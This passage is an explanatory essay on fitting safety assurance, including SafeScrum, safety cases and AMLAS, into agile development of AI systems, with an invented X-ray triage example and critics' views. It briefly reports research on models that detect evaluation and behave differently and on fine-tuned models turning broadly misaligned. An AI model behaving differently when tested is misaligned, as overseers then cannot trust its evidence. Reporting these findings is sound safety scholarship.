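# Integrating AI safety and assurance into agile software development

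## How agile teams work and what safety assurance asks of them

Agile development means building software in short cycles and revising the plan after each one. Safety assurance means finding out how a system could hurt people, reducing that risk, and showing why the remaining risk is considered tolerable. Agile methods came out of ordinary software teams in the 1990s, while assurance grew out of nuclear power, aviation and other industries where a failure can kill. A team that builds an AI system for hospitals or cars may need both. They can be hard to combine because agile teams expect to change direction as they learn, whereas safety evidence usually applies to one particular version of a system and must convince someone outside the team.

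### The Agile Manifesto

The word "agile" took on its present meaning in February 2001, when seventeen software developers representing several rival methods met at a ski resort in Utah. According to Highsmith's *History: The Agile Manifesto* (2001), they shared a sympathy for an alternative to "documentation driven, heavyweight" ways of working. They produced the very short *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001), which puts people and their interactions above processes and tools, "working software over comprehensive documentation", collaboration with customers above contract negotiation, and responding to change above sticking to a plan.

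The preference that worries safety engineers is the one for working software over comprehensive documentation, and they sometimes read too much into it. It is a ranking, and the manifesto's last sentence says that the lower-ranked items also have value. Highsmith wrote that the group embraced documentation, but not "never-maintained and rarely-used tomes". The signatories did reject counting finished documents as progress. In their companion list, *Principles behind the Agile Manifesto*, working software is the primary measure of progress. They also favoured delivery every few weeks and welcomed new requirements even late in a project.

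*Introduction to the combined Application of Agile & Safety* (2021), a guide from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, treats "Agile needs no documentation" as a misunderstanding. According to the guide, agile teams keep only necessary documents, such as those that maintainers and customers need, and replace short-lived notes with conversation.

A safety assessor still has reason to be uneasy, because they were not part of the conversation and may arrive two years after it. Documentation that is just enough for maintainers and customers can easily omit what an assessor needs. *Agile in a safety-related environment* (2022), published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, states that most organisations have stretched "working software" to include some necessary documentation. It considers agile acceptable in safety-related work provided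 that the process yields suitable evidence in time. The manifesto does not specify who decides which documentation is necessary.

### One cycle of Scrum

The manifesto states values but doesn't give a procedure. Most agile teams take their procedure from Scrum, which Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland first presented in 1995. They set out its current rules in *The 2020 Scrum Guide*. A Scrum team typically has ten people or fewer. A product owner decides what is most worth building, a Scrum master looks after the process, and the developers do the work.

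Suppose such a team is building software that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists see urgent ones first. The product owner keeps the backlog, an ordered list of everything still to do, such as flagging suspected collapsed lungs, accepting images from the new scanner and showing a confidence score. The team works in sprints, fixed periods of usually one to four weeks. At the start of each sprint, it agrees on a goal and takes a few items from the backlog. The developers alone decide how to build them, and they meet for fifteen minutes a day to adjust their plan.

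An item is finished when it meets the definition of done, the team's written conditions for finished work. For this team, the conditions might require that a second developer has reviewed the code, the tests pass and the user guide matches the screen. The team may not release an item that falls short, or even show it at the end of the sprint, and the item returns to the backlog. At the sprint review, the team shows finished work to radiologists and other interested people and changes the backlog in response to their comments. In the retrospective that follows, the team examines how it works, including its definition of done. The next sprint then starts immediately.

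Scrum has no role for an outsider who can refuse a release. Schwaber and Sutherland write that the sprint review "should never be considered a gate to releasing value", and a team may release an item mid-sprint. The only firm requirement for release is that the work meets the definition of done. An organisation can set a minimum definition for all its teams, but otherwise each team writes its own.

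### The V-model

Safety-critical industries have traditionally followed a different pattern, the V-model. *The V-model of software development* (Sommerville, 2008) describes a process in which every stage has a related testing activity. The specification stages run down the left arm of the V, the code sits at the bottom, and the testing stages run up the right arm. *Software Development Lifecycle*, part of the documentation for the software tool jamb, gives a version for the medical-software standard IEC 62304 in which unit tests check the detailed design, integration tests check the architecture, and system tests check the original requirements.

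ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, uses the V-model as its reference. The more general IEC 61508 permits any development model in principle but mentions only the V-model, as a lecture in the University of Bremen's *Systeme hoher Sicherheit und Qualität* (2017) points out. Under IEC 61508, a team may therefore use another model, but it must still carry out safety work in every phase.

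Under a V-model, the X-ray team and the hospital would settle the requirements before design began, and many months later the system test would check the finished product against them. The assessor can work from fixed requirements and trace each one to its test. However, mistakes in the requirements surface late. If radiologists ignore the urgent flag, nobody may notice until the product is complete. A Scrum team would probably find out at the first or second sprint review, but a requirement it tested in March may have changed by June.

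Short cycles have one advantage for assessors, according to ZVEI, because every iteration runs through the whole process and an auditor can inspect all of it at any time. Halfway through a sequential project, an auditor can judge only the steps the team has already taken.

### Hazards, evidence and the safety case

Assurance starts from the harm a system could cause. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. For the X-ray software, one hazard is a wrong ranking, and the hazardous event is an image showing a collapsed lung sitting at the bottom of the queue all night.

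The team first tries to eliminate hazards, perhaps by dropping a planned feature that would hide apparently normal images. Where it cannot, it makes the harm less likely or less severe, for example by having a radiologist check the bottom of the queue every few hours. It records all this in a hazard log, and a named person accepts the remaining risk. British regulation expects that risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which allows the person responsible to stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. ISO 26262 places the hazard analysis in the concept phase, before product development starts, but a team that rewrites its backlog every fortnight has to keep going back to it.

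The test results, analyses and records that support a claim about safety are the assurance evidence. A safety case ties them together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain its usual parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from one to the other. With invented figures, a fragment of the X-ray team's safety case might run as follows:

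- **Claim.** At this hospital, no more than one collapsed lung in 10,000 will wait over four hours because of the software.
- **Argument.** A long wait requires two failures: the software ranks the image low, and no radiologist reaches the bottom of the queue within four hours. Each happens at most once in 100 cases. If they are independent, both happen together at most once in 100 × 100 = 10,000.
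- **Evidence.** A test on 1,000 past X-rays of collapsed lungs, and six months of records showing how long low-ranked images waited.

A critic would challenge the argument. Busy nights may produce both hurried, blurred images and overworked radiologists. The two failures would then tend to coincide, and the true figure would be worse than one in 10,000 even though every test result was accurate. Feakins and colleagues find that one published framework for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) omits the argument linking evidence to claim. It bases a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence.

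Their larger complaint is that most work on frontier AI examines a finished model and reasons only about its deployment, whereas a safety case is meant to accompany a system from the start of development until its retirement. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and the tests before release are one step among many. Safety professionals use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely ratifies a decision already made. Writing the safety case in the last month fits poorly with agile development and is poor assurance anyway, but a document that the team must keep revising is not obviously incompatible with agile.

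### What changes when the software is an AI system

In conventional software, people write the rules that the program follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that modern AI relies on deep learning, in which models learn from data instead. When a model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. No line of code in the X-ray model describes a collapsed lung. The V-model therefore loses the lower part of its left arm, because there is no detailed design for a unit test to check. Lee and colleagues observe that developers discover much of what a large model can do only after training it. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the difficulty of determining what to test among the risks in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Neither safety engineering nor agile development offers much help with these problems. ZVEI concedes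 that ISO 26262 deals only briefly with configuration and calibration data, and that Scrum has no approach to handling data.

Lee and colleagues conclude that safety arguments are moving from how developers designed a system to how it behaves. This is in tension with the view of Feakins and colleagues that good behaviour in tests was never enough. Both positions have some merit. A team can record why it chose its training data and what it filtered out, and those are engineering decisions like any others. But they predict behaviour much less precisely than a design specification does, so a safety argument has to rely more on testing than it would for an engine.

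A test of ordinary code normally passes or fails, and gives the same result when repeated, whereas a test of a learned model yields an error rate. If the X-ray model ranks four of the 1,000 collapsed lungs too low, its measured error rate is 0.4%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 1%, which is why the safety case above used one in 100. Even a perfect score on 300 images would not rule out a true rate of nearly 1%. A definition of done for such a model therefore needs a threshold, which somebody has to choose and defend.

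A good test score may also fail to predict how a model behaves in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that general-purpose models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated and may then behave differently. It adds that the risk is not necessarily low when a red team, a group that deliberately looks for weaknesses, finds none.

Engineers who change one part of a conventional program can usually trace which other parts depend on it and concentrate their retesting there. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) showed that this approach can fail badly for AI. The researchers fine-tuned language models to write insecure code by training them further on a small set of examples. The models then behaved badly on matters unrelated to coding, including by asserting that humans should be enslaved.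 *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that other researchers have since produced the effect with incorrect advice and even with data whose individual samples look innocuous, such as aesthetic preferences. Researchers still disagree about why it happens.

Researchers set up these experiments to study the effect, so the results do not show how often routine updates would cause it. They do make it hard to argue that a change is safe because it was small or concerned something other than safety. Changes can also come from outside the team. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice.

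People take four broad positions on how to reconcile agile development with AI assurance. Some would add safety work to Scrum, as the variant SafeScrum does. Others hold that agile habits work against safety and that developers should slow down. Advocates of continuous assurance want to keep the pace and have automated tools renew the evidence with every change. Supporters of staged release would start with a few users and widen access as they learn from use. They disagree mainly about when an update invalidates earlier evidence, whether safety testing can keep pace with releases, what a team must write down and when (the EU AI Act now has rules on this), and who has the authority to stop a release.

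## Adding safety work to Scrum

Advocates of adding safety work to Scrum hold that agile development and safety assurance are compatible once a team has agreed which tasks belong inside the sprints. Their most fully developed method is SafeScrum. According to SINTEF's *SafeScrum*, a short history from the Norwegian research institute that helped create the method, the idea came up when safety experts met an agile expert in 2011. They wanted a way to build systems that need certification under IEC 61508. Certification bodies said in 2015 that they would accept the approach. A few experts on the standard's committee objected at first, but the committee accepted it that year.

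Certifiers accept SafeScrum, so teams may use it. Their acceptance does not establish that the method finds hazards as well as a slower process would, or that it still works when the software is a trained model.

### Sorting the clauses of IEC 61508

The founding paper, Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen's *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software* (2012), checks Scrum against part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software. An expert on software safety, a certified safety assessor and an expert on agile development judged whether a team would fulfil each of 372 clauses by using Scrum. They marked a clause "OK" if Scrum already met it, "?" if it needed discussion, and "Not OK" if either Scrum or the standard would have to adapt.

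The first pass left 49 clauses marked "?" or "Not OK", so ordinary Scrum met the other 323 (87% of the total). The three experts then discussed each clause marked "?" until they could place it in one of the other two groups. In a second round, they moved most of the planning out of Scrum, which removed more of the conflicts and left 15 clauses.

| Area | Clauses | Proposed adaptation |
|---|---|---|
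| Documentation and proof of conformance | 7 | A separate documentation team works beside the developers, and the assessor accepts items such as whiteboard photographs and test logs |
| Design | 4 | The team settles the high-level architecture before the first sprint |
| Planning | 3 | A series of verification and validation plans replaces the single plan |
| Traceability | 1 | The team links safety requirements to functions and maintains the links in every sprint |

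The small number somewhat understates the difficulty of fitting safety work into Scrum, because a count gives the same weight to a clause on the format of a record as to one on the design of the system. Nine of the fifteen clauses come from a single subsection about designing the system and ensuring its safety. When a clause is moved outside Scrum, somebody still has to do the work, such as the hazard analysis or the validation plan, and the developers may have to wait for it.

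The result also depends on the standard. In *Safety standards and Scrum* (2013), Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen repeated the exercise and found six clauses needing adaptation in IEC 60880, the standard for software in nuclear plants, and twenty in EN 50128, the one for railways. They conceded that there is "no final solution" to assessors' disagreement about what counts as proof that a team has complied. The 2012 paper was a theoretical analysis and called for companies to try the method with their assessors.

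### From hazard analysis to final validation

In SafeScrum, safety specialists define the system's concept and scope, analyse its hazards and write the overall safety requirements before the first sprint. They remain responsible for safety analysis of the whole system once the sprints begin. Stålhane and colleagues call this separation of concerns and justify it by arguing that software developers are not necessarily good at identifying hazards or writing safety plans.

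The requirements then go into two backlogs, one for functions and one for safety. They are separated because the authors observed in their own work that functional requirements change considerably during a project, while safety requirements are quite stable. Cross-references between the backlogs show which safety requirements a new function could affect.

Agile teams often write a requirement as a user story, a short description of a feature from the user's point of view. *Safety Stories* (2016) extended the idea to stories that contain one or more safety requirements, to give developers and safety staff a shared understanding of the problem. Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane (2018), in *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, give a template: "To keep *function* safe, the system must *achieve or avoid something*." Each safety story refers back to the analysis that produced it. The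 paper also lists hazard stories, which describe how harm could occur, among the practices that help a team manage its requirements.

A drone project at the University of Notre Dame provides a worked example. In *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser start with the hazard of inaccurate satellite positioning. Two drones could come too close without anyone noticing, collide and fall on bystanders. The corresponding safety story requires each drone's coordinates to be accurate within one metre at all times. Three design decisions follow:

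- In a city, each drone uses at least two independent means of finding its position.
- If they conflict, the system assumes the shortest reported distance between two drones.
- The drones carry a more precise form of satellite positioning, accurate to two centimetres.

Traceability means keeping the links from a hazard to the safety story, and from there to the design, code and tests. An assessor can then start from a hazard such as a drone collision and find the relevant test, and a developer who wants to change the positioning code can see which hazard that code guards against.

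Each SafeScrum sprint is a small V-model with its own planning, development, testing and verification. The daily meeting gains a fourth question, on whether completed work affects safety. If somebody says yes, the people with the right knowledge stay to resolve the issue, and call in a safety expert or the assessor if they can't. Independent testers write at least some of the tests. At the end of the sprint, the team checks the new increment against its functional requirements and validates its reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. Any new hazard adds items to the safety backlog.

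If the team finds while revising the backlog that safety requirements may have to change, Myklebust and colleagues call for a change impact analysis to determine what else the change could affect. They expect most backlog revisions not to need one.

The assessor takes part from the first day, mainly so that the team can ask whether a particular form of evidence will be acceptable before producing it. This involvement could make it awkward for the assessor to reject the result later. Stålhane and colleagues therefore suggest using one assessor as a "sparring partner" during the project and another for certification, preferably from the same organisation. Some readers might want the two assessors to be more independent of each other.

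After the last sprint, the whole system goes through a final validation. Much of the economic case for SafeScrum depends on Stålhane and colleagues' expectation that this validation will be less extensive than usual, because the team has already validated most of the system piece by piece.

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser object to the separation of concerns, and their project provides some evidence for their objection. Six team members spent about 80 person-hours on hazard analysis at the start, yet many hazards emerged only through field tests, meetings with firefighters and other users, and design discussions. In a survey they cite, half of the 31 practitioners reported that hazard analysis at the start of a project did not always identify safety problems. Their variant, SafetyScrum, puts more of the analysis inside the Scrum process. It adds a Safety Master, who is responsible for all safety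 tasks, and a record of "safety debt", which tracks how far the current product is from being safe.

SafeScrum allows for hazards that appear late, so the disagreement is mostly about how many to expect and who should look for them. A railway signalling team can reasonably do most of the analysis first because the field has decades of hazard logs. That is probably not possible with unfamiliar technology, and AI projects are usually more like the drone work than railway signalling in this respect.

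### The agile safety plan and the agile safety case

A safety plan sets out who will do which safety activities, when, and with what resources. In *The Agile Safety Plan* (2016), Myklebust, Stålhane and Lyngby observe that companies often start writing the plan too late because they think they must first know everything about the project. The paper proposes starting with what the team knows and adding the rest as it becomes available.

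They took the contents that the railway standard EN 50126 prescribes for a safety plan and added an agile adaptation to most items. For example, the team defines the architecture before the first sprint but lets the detailed design evolve. The plan specifies which verification tasks belong inside the sprints, and the team considers at sprint planning whether the plan needs an update. The team also discusses with the assessor which records it can keep in databases and tools instead of documents.

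The plan also names the software tools, because a faulty tool can make a product unsafe. IEC 61508 divides tools into three classes. T1 contains tools such as text editors, whose outputs cannot contribute to the finished program. T2 contains testing tools, which might miss a defect but cannot create one. T3 contains tools such as compilers, whose output becomes part of the program. The team needs a certificate or some other assurance for anything in T2 or T3.

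The agile safety case applies the same approach to the argument that the system is safe. SINTEF reports that some manufacturers issued their safety case as late as six months after writing the last code. Myklebust and Stålhane responded with a book, *The Agile Safety Case* (2018), which deals with railway signalling. The team begins the safety case at the start of the project and adds claims, arguments and evidence as it builds the system. An unfinished safety case is useful because it shows which safety problems remain unsolved.

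Myklebust, Stålhane and Wu (2022), in *Agile safety case for vehicle trial operations*, later applied the idea to trials of self-driving buses. The buses followed a fixed route at 12 to 30 kilometres an hour, and many could not steer around an obstacle. An early safety case for such a bus contains many application conditions, which are rules the operator must observe, each linked to at least one hazard. As the bus improves, the developers can remove some of these conditions. When a security patch is necessary, an impact analysis determines whether it affects safety. If it does, the safety case needs an update. Otherwise the manufacturer can install the patch without one.

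Agile safety cases have reportedly made developers more aware of safety across more than a hundred projects, mainly on railways. This claim comes from the method's own creators, who give no measurements. An assessor may also approve each part as it arrives without ever judging the whole. The top claim of a safety case often depends on how the parts combine, as the X-ray team's assumption of two independent failures did.

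### The Stuttgart case study

In *An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems*, Wang, Ramadani and Wagner (2017) tested S-Scrum, a close relative of SafeScrum, on a real project. S-Scrum keeps the preparatory phases and the safety backlog but uses a different hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). With STPA, a team looks for inadequate control of the system instead of failures of its parts, which are the focus of older techniques. The analysis can start from a rough architecture, so it suits a team that hasn't finished its design.

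Between March 2016 and March 2017, fourteen students at the University of Stuttgart built a smart home that included a coffee machine, a parking system and a smoke alarm. They used ordinary Scrum for five sprints and S-Scrum for the next four. The researchers then changed the process to deal with the problems they had found, and ran four more sprints as a second stage.

In sprint 6, the first with safety analysis, the safety expert found six software hazards and derived 15 safety requirements, and the team mitigated three of the hazards. In sprint 7, the expert found ten hazards and derived 24 requirements, and the team mitigated six hazards. The researchers could trace every requirement to a hazard. Thirteen developers rated the process on 15 aspects of agility. Most ratings were slightly worse than for ordinary Scrum, and the rating for when planning took place was strongly negative.

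Interviews with five developers and the Scrum master identified six problems. Some developers thought functions mattered more than safety. Communication with the safety expert was poor, partly because the expert worked in another room and at different times. Safety requirements came too late to influence design and testing. The team planned too little at the start of each sprint, and began that planning too late. Nobody had defined when a safety requirement was complete.

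In the second stage, one developer became an internal safety expert, alongside an external one. The researchers added a weekly safety meeting, an agile safety plan and a meeting before sprint planning to prepare safety requirements. They also wrote acceptance criteria in a "Given-When-Then" format, which states a starting situation, an event and the system's required response. Most agility ratings remained good, although technical design scored slightly lower. Wang and colleagues concluded that the changes had generally improved safety assurance.

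That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Sprint 10, under the improved process, produced fewer safety requirements than sprint 7, which the authors attribute to completing the STPA analysis once instead of twice. The counts therefore depend partly on how often the team completes the analysis. They also depend on what the team was building, and a rise in identified hazards could mean better analysis or a more hazardous product. The study had no second team building the same smart home under a V-model for comparison, and it did not measure whether the finished product was safer.

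The S-Scrum study lists several limits. The participants were students, not professionals, and the researchers who graded them may have influenced their answers. One author was both product owner and safety expert in sprints 6 and 7. The periods under S-Scrum were shorter than planned, and it is unclear whether the results apply in industry. Two interviewees from the German company EPLAN described similar preparatory meetings in their own work, which suggests that the changes are at least practical.

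The study is better evidence about obstacles than about safety. A safety expert who sits apart from the team and arrives after planning will have little influence, regardless of the documented process. Finding a hazard in a sprint also does not guarantee that the team will deal with it in that sprint. The students mitigated nine of the 16 hazards they found in sprints 6 and 7.

### A sprint on the X-ray software

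In an invented example, the X-ray team from the previous section takes the backlog item "accept images from the new scanner", a machine that staff wheel to the bedside. At the preparatory meeting, a radiologist points out that many of these patients will be lying down. Trapped air then collects at the front of the chest, so a collapsed lung looks different from how it looks in the model's training images, almost all of which show standing patients.

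The team writes a hazard story and a safety story, and sets an acceptance criterion that the model must rank no more than one of 500 collapsed lungs too low. If the model meets it, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below one in 100, the figure in its safety case. The model ranks nine too low, so it fails the criterion.

Collecting enough bedside images to retrain the model would take three months, so the team instead adds a rule in ordinary code that marks every bedside image urgent, whatever the model's score. At the sprint review, the radiologists accept the dozen or so extra urgent images a night. The safety expert adds a new hazard to the safety backlog because the extra images might delay other urgent ones.

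| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard story | The model has seen few patients lying down, so it may rank a collapsed lung on a bedside image low, and the patient may wait all night. |
| Safety story | To keep the ranking safe, the system must avoid placing collapsed lungs on bedside images low in the queue. |
| Criterion for the model | Given 500 bedside images of collapsed lungs kept out of training, when the model ranks them, then it ranks no more than one low. **Failed: nine.** |
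| Criterion for the rule | Given an image from the mobile scanner, or one that does not identify its scanner, when it arrives, then the software marks it urgent. **Passed: all 60 test images.** |
| Evidence | Both test reports, with the versions of the model, code and test images; the radiologists' comments; the new entry in the hazard log. |
| Safety case, old line | The software ranks a collapsed lung low at most once in 100 cases. |
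| Safety case, new line | On images of standing patients, the software ranks a collapsed lung low at most once in 100 cases. It marks all bedside images urgent. |

The failed test stays in the evidence because it shows why the rule exists. Without it, a developer might delete the rule a year later to shorten the urgent list.

### What carries over to a trained model

In this sprint SafeScrum worked well, but the team solved its problem with conventional software. Suppose three months later it retrains the model on bedside images so that it can remove the rule. Much of SafeScrum still applies. The team can still analyse hazards first, keep a safety backlog, ask about safety every day and talk to the assessor early, because these practices do not depend on what is inside the software. Safety stories may be even more useful than before, since they describe what the system must achieve without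 specifying how.

Traceability only partly carries over. The team can link the safety story to the new training images, the model version and the test results, but not to a piece of code. The link to the training images records what the team hoped the model would learn from them, and only the test results give evidence that it did.

Change impact analysis is affected more, because retraining can alter behaviour anywhere, as it did in the experiments by Betley and colleagues. The X-ray team would have to repeat its tests on standing patients even though it had added only images of patients lying down. The same problem weakens the case for a lighter final validation. In conventional software, the work of earlier sprints remains in the next increment, but a retrained model replaces its predecessor, so earlier test results describe a model that is no longer in use.

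The rules for tools also fit machine learning awkwardly. Training software produces the model, so it would seem to belong with compilers in class T3, as IEC 61508 defines it. But a certificate for the training software would provide little evidence about the model, whose behaviour depends heavily on the data.

Then there is the length of a sprint. Romao, Villamizar and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Management for Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 papers and found that the most prominent difficulty was estimating how long the work would take. Experiments overran their sprints, and the steps of preparing data, training and evaluating depended on one another too closely to divide into small independent items. The papers propose various remedies:

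- Teams write "data stories" and "model stories" alongside their user stories.
- One framework plans machine-learning work two sprints ahead of the software that needs it.
- Others let an iteration run until a capability is ready, but hold the review meetings at regular intervals.
- Some teams replace Scrum with Kanban, a method with no sprints.

Several of these would disrupt SafeScrum, in which safety validation happens at the end of a sprint. A team with flexible iterations could validate each candidate model instead. The evidence for the remedies is limited. Of the 27 papers, 13 mainly propose solutions and only one reports an experiment. Romao and colleagues group the recommendations under eight themes, which include ethics but not safety.

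Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York address the problem of evidence more directly. Their *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* explains how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and the stages can repeat. In an example from *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, a failed verification sends the team back to data management.

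AMLAS and SafeScrum complement each other reasonably well. AMLAS specifies what evidence a trained model needs, while SafeScrum covers who produces evidence and when. But using both could take a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, reports that the process produces 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. A team that retrained its model every month would need to know which of the 34 it could reuse. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026), which proposes reusable templates, notes that the field still lacks a coherent structure that developers can apply across model types and lifecycle stages.

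SafeScrum's developers have also turned to AI. In *Compliance with Regulations, AI, and Functional Safety Standards* (2025), a chapter of their book on the EU AI Act and the agile safety plan, Myklebust, Stålhane and Vatn match articles of the Act to existing standards and conclude that the standards "are not sufficient today". They found only three documents that combine AI with functional safety. In *Which Chapters and Topics Should Be Included in a Safety Case?* (2025), they propose new parts for the safety case, including an AI safety report, a part on human oversight and a description of the conditions in which the system may operate. The X-ray team could record its restriction to standing patients in that description. However, a list of chapters and topics does not specify how much to retest after retraining, which is where SafeScrum needs the most help.

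If safety cases are to change this often, assessors also need new methods. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) notes that engineers have put considerable effort into building safety cases for self-driving vehicles, but systematic ways of evaluating those cases remain underdeveloped. It proposes a three-stage assessment that includes comparing a new argument with safety cases that experts have already reviewed.

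## The case that agile practice works against AI safety

Kelts and Sharma (2023) argue in *Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety* that agile development is "a recipe for algorithmic disaster" unless it changes seriously. They are much less hopeful than advocates of SafeScrum, who assume that a team will do its safety work once the process has a place for it. Steven Kelts, who teaches technology ethics at Princeton, and Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, wrote after governments had published a series of principles for responsible AI without explaining how a team working in sprints should follow them.

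The critics consider a wider range of harms than those in a typical safety case, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Most of their evidence comes from people who work on those problems.

### Four practices that fit badly with sprints

An impact assessment examines whom a system could harm and how. Kelts and Sharma argue that a team can carry one out only if it knows the system's final use, and that in agile development the use keeps changing. Suppose the X-ray team has assessed software that sorts a queue. At a sprint review, radiologists ask for a "probably normal" label, and the team adds it two weeks later. Busy doctors then start sending patients home because of the label. The software now helps to rule out disease, a use that nobody has assessed, although every step was small and the customer asked for it. This is probably the critics' best point. A team could require a new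 assessment whenever the use changes, but somebody would have to notice the change.

Second, they claim that checks on training data cause delay, which agile teams try to avoid, because the checks must come before training. Scrum allows a team to include such checks in its definition of done. The harder, practical problem is that work on data often overruns a sprint, as Romao and colleagues found.

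Audits need records of decisions, but a team can follow every rule of Scrum and leave no record of why it chose one set of training data over another, unless a law or a customer requires one. Kelts and Sharma call agile "allergic to documentation", though this overstates the Agile Manifesto's position.

Finally, the critics expect an agile team to patch the weaknesses that red-teaming reveals instead of rethinking the design. The X-ray team did this when it marked all bedside images urgent. The patch was sensible, but it makes the problem look solved, so retraining the model may never reach the top of the backlog.

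Kelts and Sharma also worry that teams will tune a model to pass its automated checks, much as schools teach to the test. They argue from the rules and habits of agile teams and give no figures on how often any of this happens.

### Small tasks and scattered knowledge

The critics consider the flow of information an even more serious problem. Agile teams break work into small tasks and report progress daily, and companies tie pay and promotion to finishing tasks quickly. According to Kelts and Sharma, developers then keep what they know to themselves, and two choices that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. Each developer can also assume that somebody else is responsible for the whole system.

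Interviews with 27 AI engineers partly support this. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) found that the engineers consistently acknowledged possible harms but thought dealing with them was someone else's job. One engineer, who built demonstrations of machine translation, left responsibility for bias to the client who would deploy the service. Another, who made virtual-reality software for defence companies, was relieved that programme managers kept him away from customers.

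Such interviews are good for learning how engineers reason, but not how common that reasoning is. The attitude they reveal is also not specific to agile. Widder and Nafus trace it to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts, which has been standard since the 1970s. The second engineer's distance from customers is the opposite of what the Agile Manifesto recommends.

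In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) explains in more detail why good intentions fail. This gap exists when the people making a decision lack the knowledge to judge it ethically, even though the organisation as a whole may have that knowledge. Gogoll identifies three causes and illustrates them with an insurance company.

A data engineer there adds a step that turns customers' addresses into neighbourhood statistics, which improves the model's predictions. The statistics also correlate with race. The engineer knows about the step, the actuaries know that the model will set health and life insurance prices, and the lawyers know that many jurisdictions forbid pricing by race. Because the knowledge is dispersed, no one sees the whole problem. There is also an interpretive deficit, because the engineer thinks of the step as better data and has no reason to mention it. If the engineer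 does raise a concern, it may lose credibility as it is passed on. Managers refer it to the lawyers, who do not understand the step and advise everyone to proceed with caution.

*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) provides some evidence for the last cause. In 75 interviews with technologists, Widder found that some ethics practices had gained legitimacy by relying on automation and numbers. A developer with a well-founded worry but no measurement to support it is therefore at a disadvantage.

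Gogoll also gives the gap a size. An ethically relevant relation links a fact about how the software works to a fact about its use, as in the link between the address step and insurance prices. For any decision,

gap = 1 − (relevant relations that influence the decision ÷ all relevant relations).

The middle column below contains Gogoll's invented example. The right-hand column changes one thing: colleagues now take every recognised concern seriously.

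| Relations | Gogoll's example | Every recognised concern taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the decision | 10 | 10 |
| Visible to at least one person | 6 | 6 |
| Recognised as ethical matters | 3 | 3 |
| Influencing the decision | 1 | 3 |
| **Gap** | **90%** | **70%** |

Gogoll concludes that removing one cause while leaving the other two brings no net improvement. The right-hand column contradicts this, since better listening alone cuts the gap from 90% to 70%. The weaker conclusion that no single measure will close the gap does follow. Gogoll's paper is conceptual and has no new data, so it cannot show how large the gap is in real companies.

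### The Fordham simulation

On 26 April 2024, Kelts and Sharma brought scholars, reporters, researchers and programmers to Fordham Law School to experience the problem for themselves in a simulation (*Leveling Up to Responsible AI Through Simulations*, 2024). The participants played the staff of a phone company that was adding an AI assistant to its handsets. Over several sprints, they had to decide whether to move training data off the phone, what to do with health data from users who tracked their periods, and how far the assistant could act inside other apps. Later in the simulation, a large country passed a "right to be forgotten" law, and they had to retrain the model.

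All the players took unfamiliar roles, so a lawyer, for example, had to question an engineer instead of announcing the answer. They struggled to anticipate harm, include everyone's views or keep track of their reasons when decisions came quickly. Discussion often stopped when someone who seemed to have authority stated a legal position, and others disengaged because they believed the expert had covered everything. When problems emerged in later sprints, some regretted having stayed silent. Job titles alone affected what people argued for, and players whose advice the group ignored became disillusioned.

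The exercise makes the critics' account more plausible, but it is weak evidence about agile. No second group worked through the same decisions under a slower process, and Kelts and Sharma report impressions rather than measurements. They also built much of the difficulty into the game by giving people jobs they did not know how to do. They adapted the game from Princeton University's *Agile Ethics* teaching programme, which deliberately puts players under pressure over jobs, promotions and money. Deference to a lawyer could end a discussion just as easily in a V-model project.

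Some of the game's simplifications helped the players. Kelts and Sharma point out that everyone was in the same room and that the consequences of a decision appeared almost immediately. In a real company, departments work separately and reports of harm arrive slowly.

### Ethics workers in launch-centred companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) offers better evidence about real companies. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Product teams were generally friendly to the ethics workers, but the workers still faced three obstacles.

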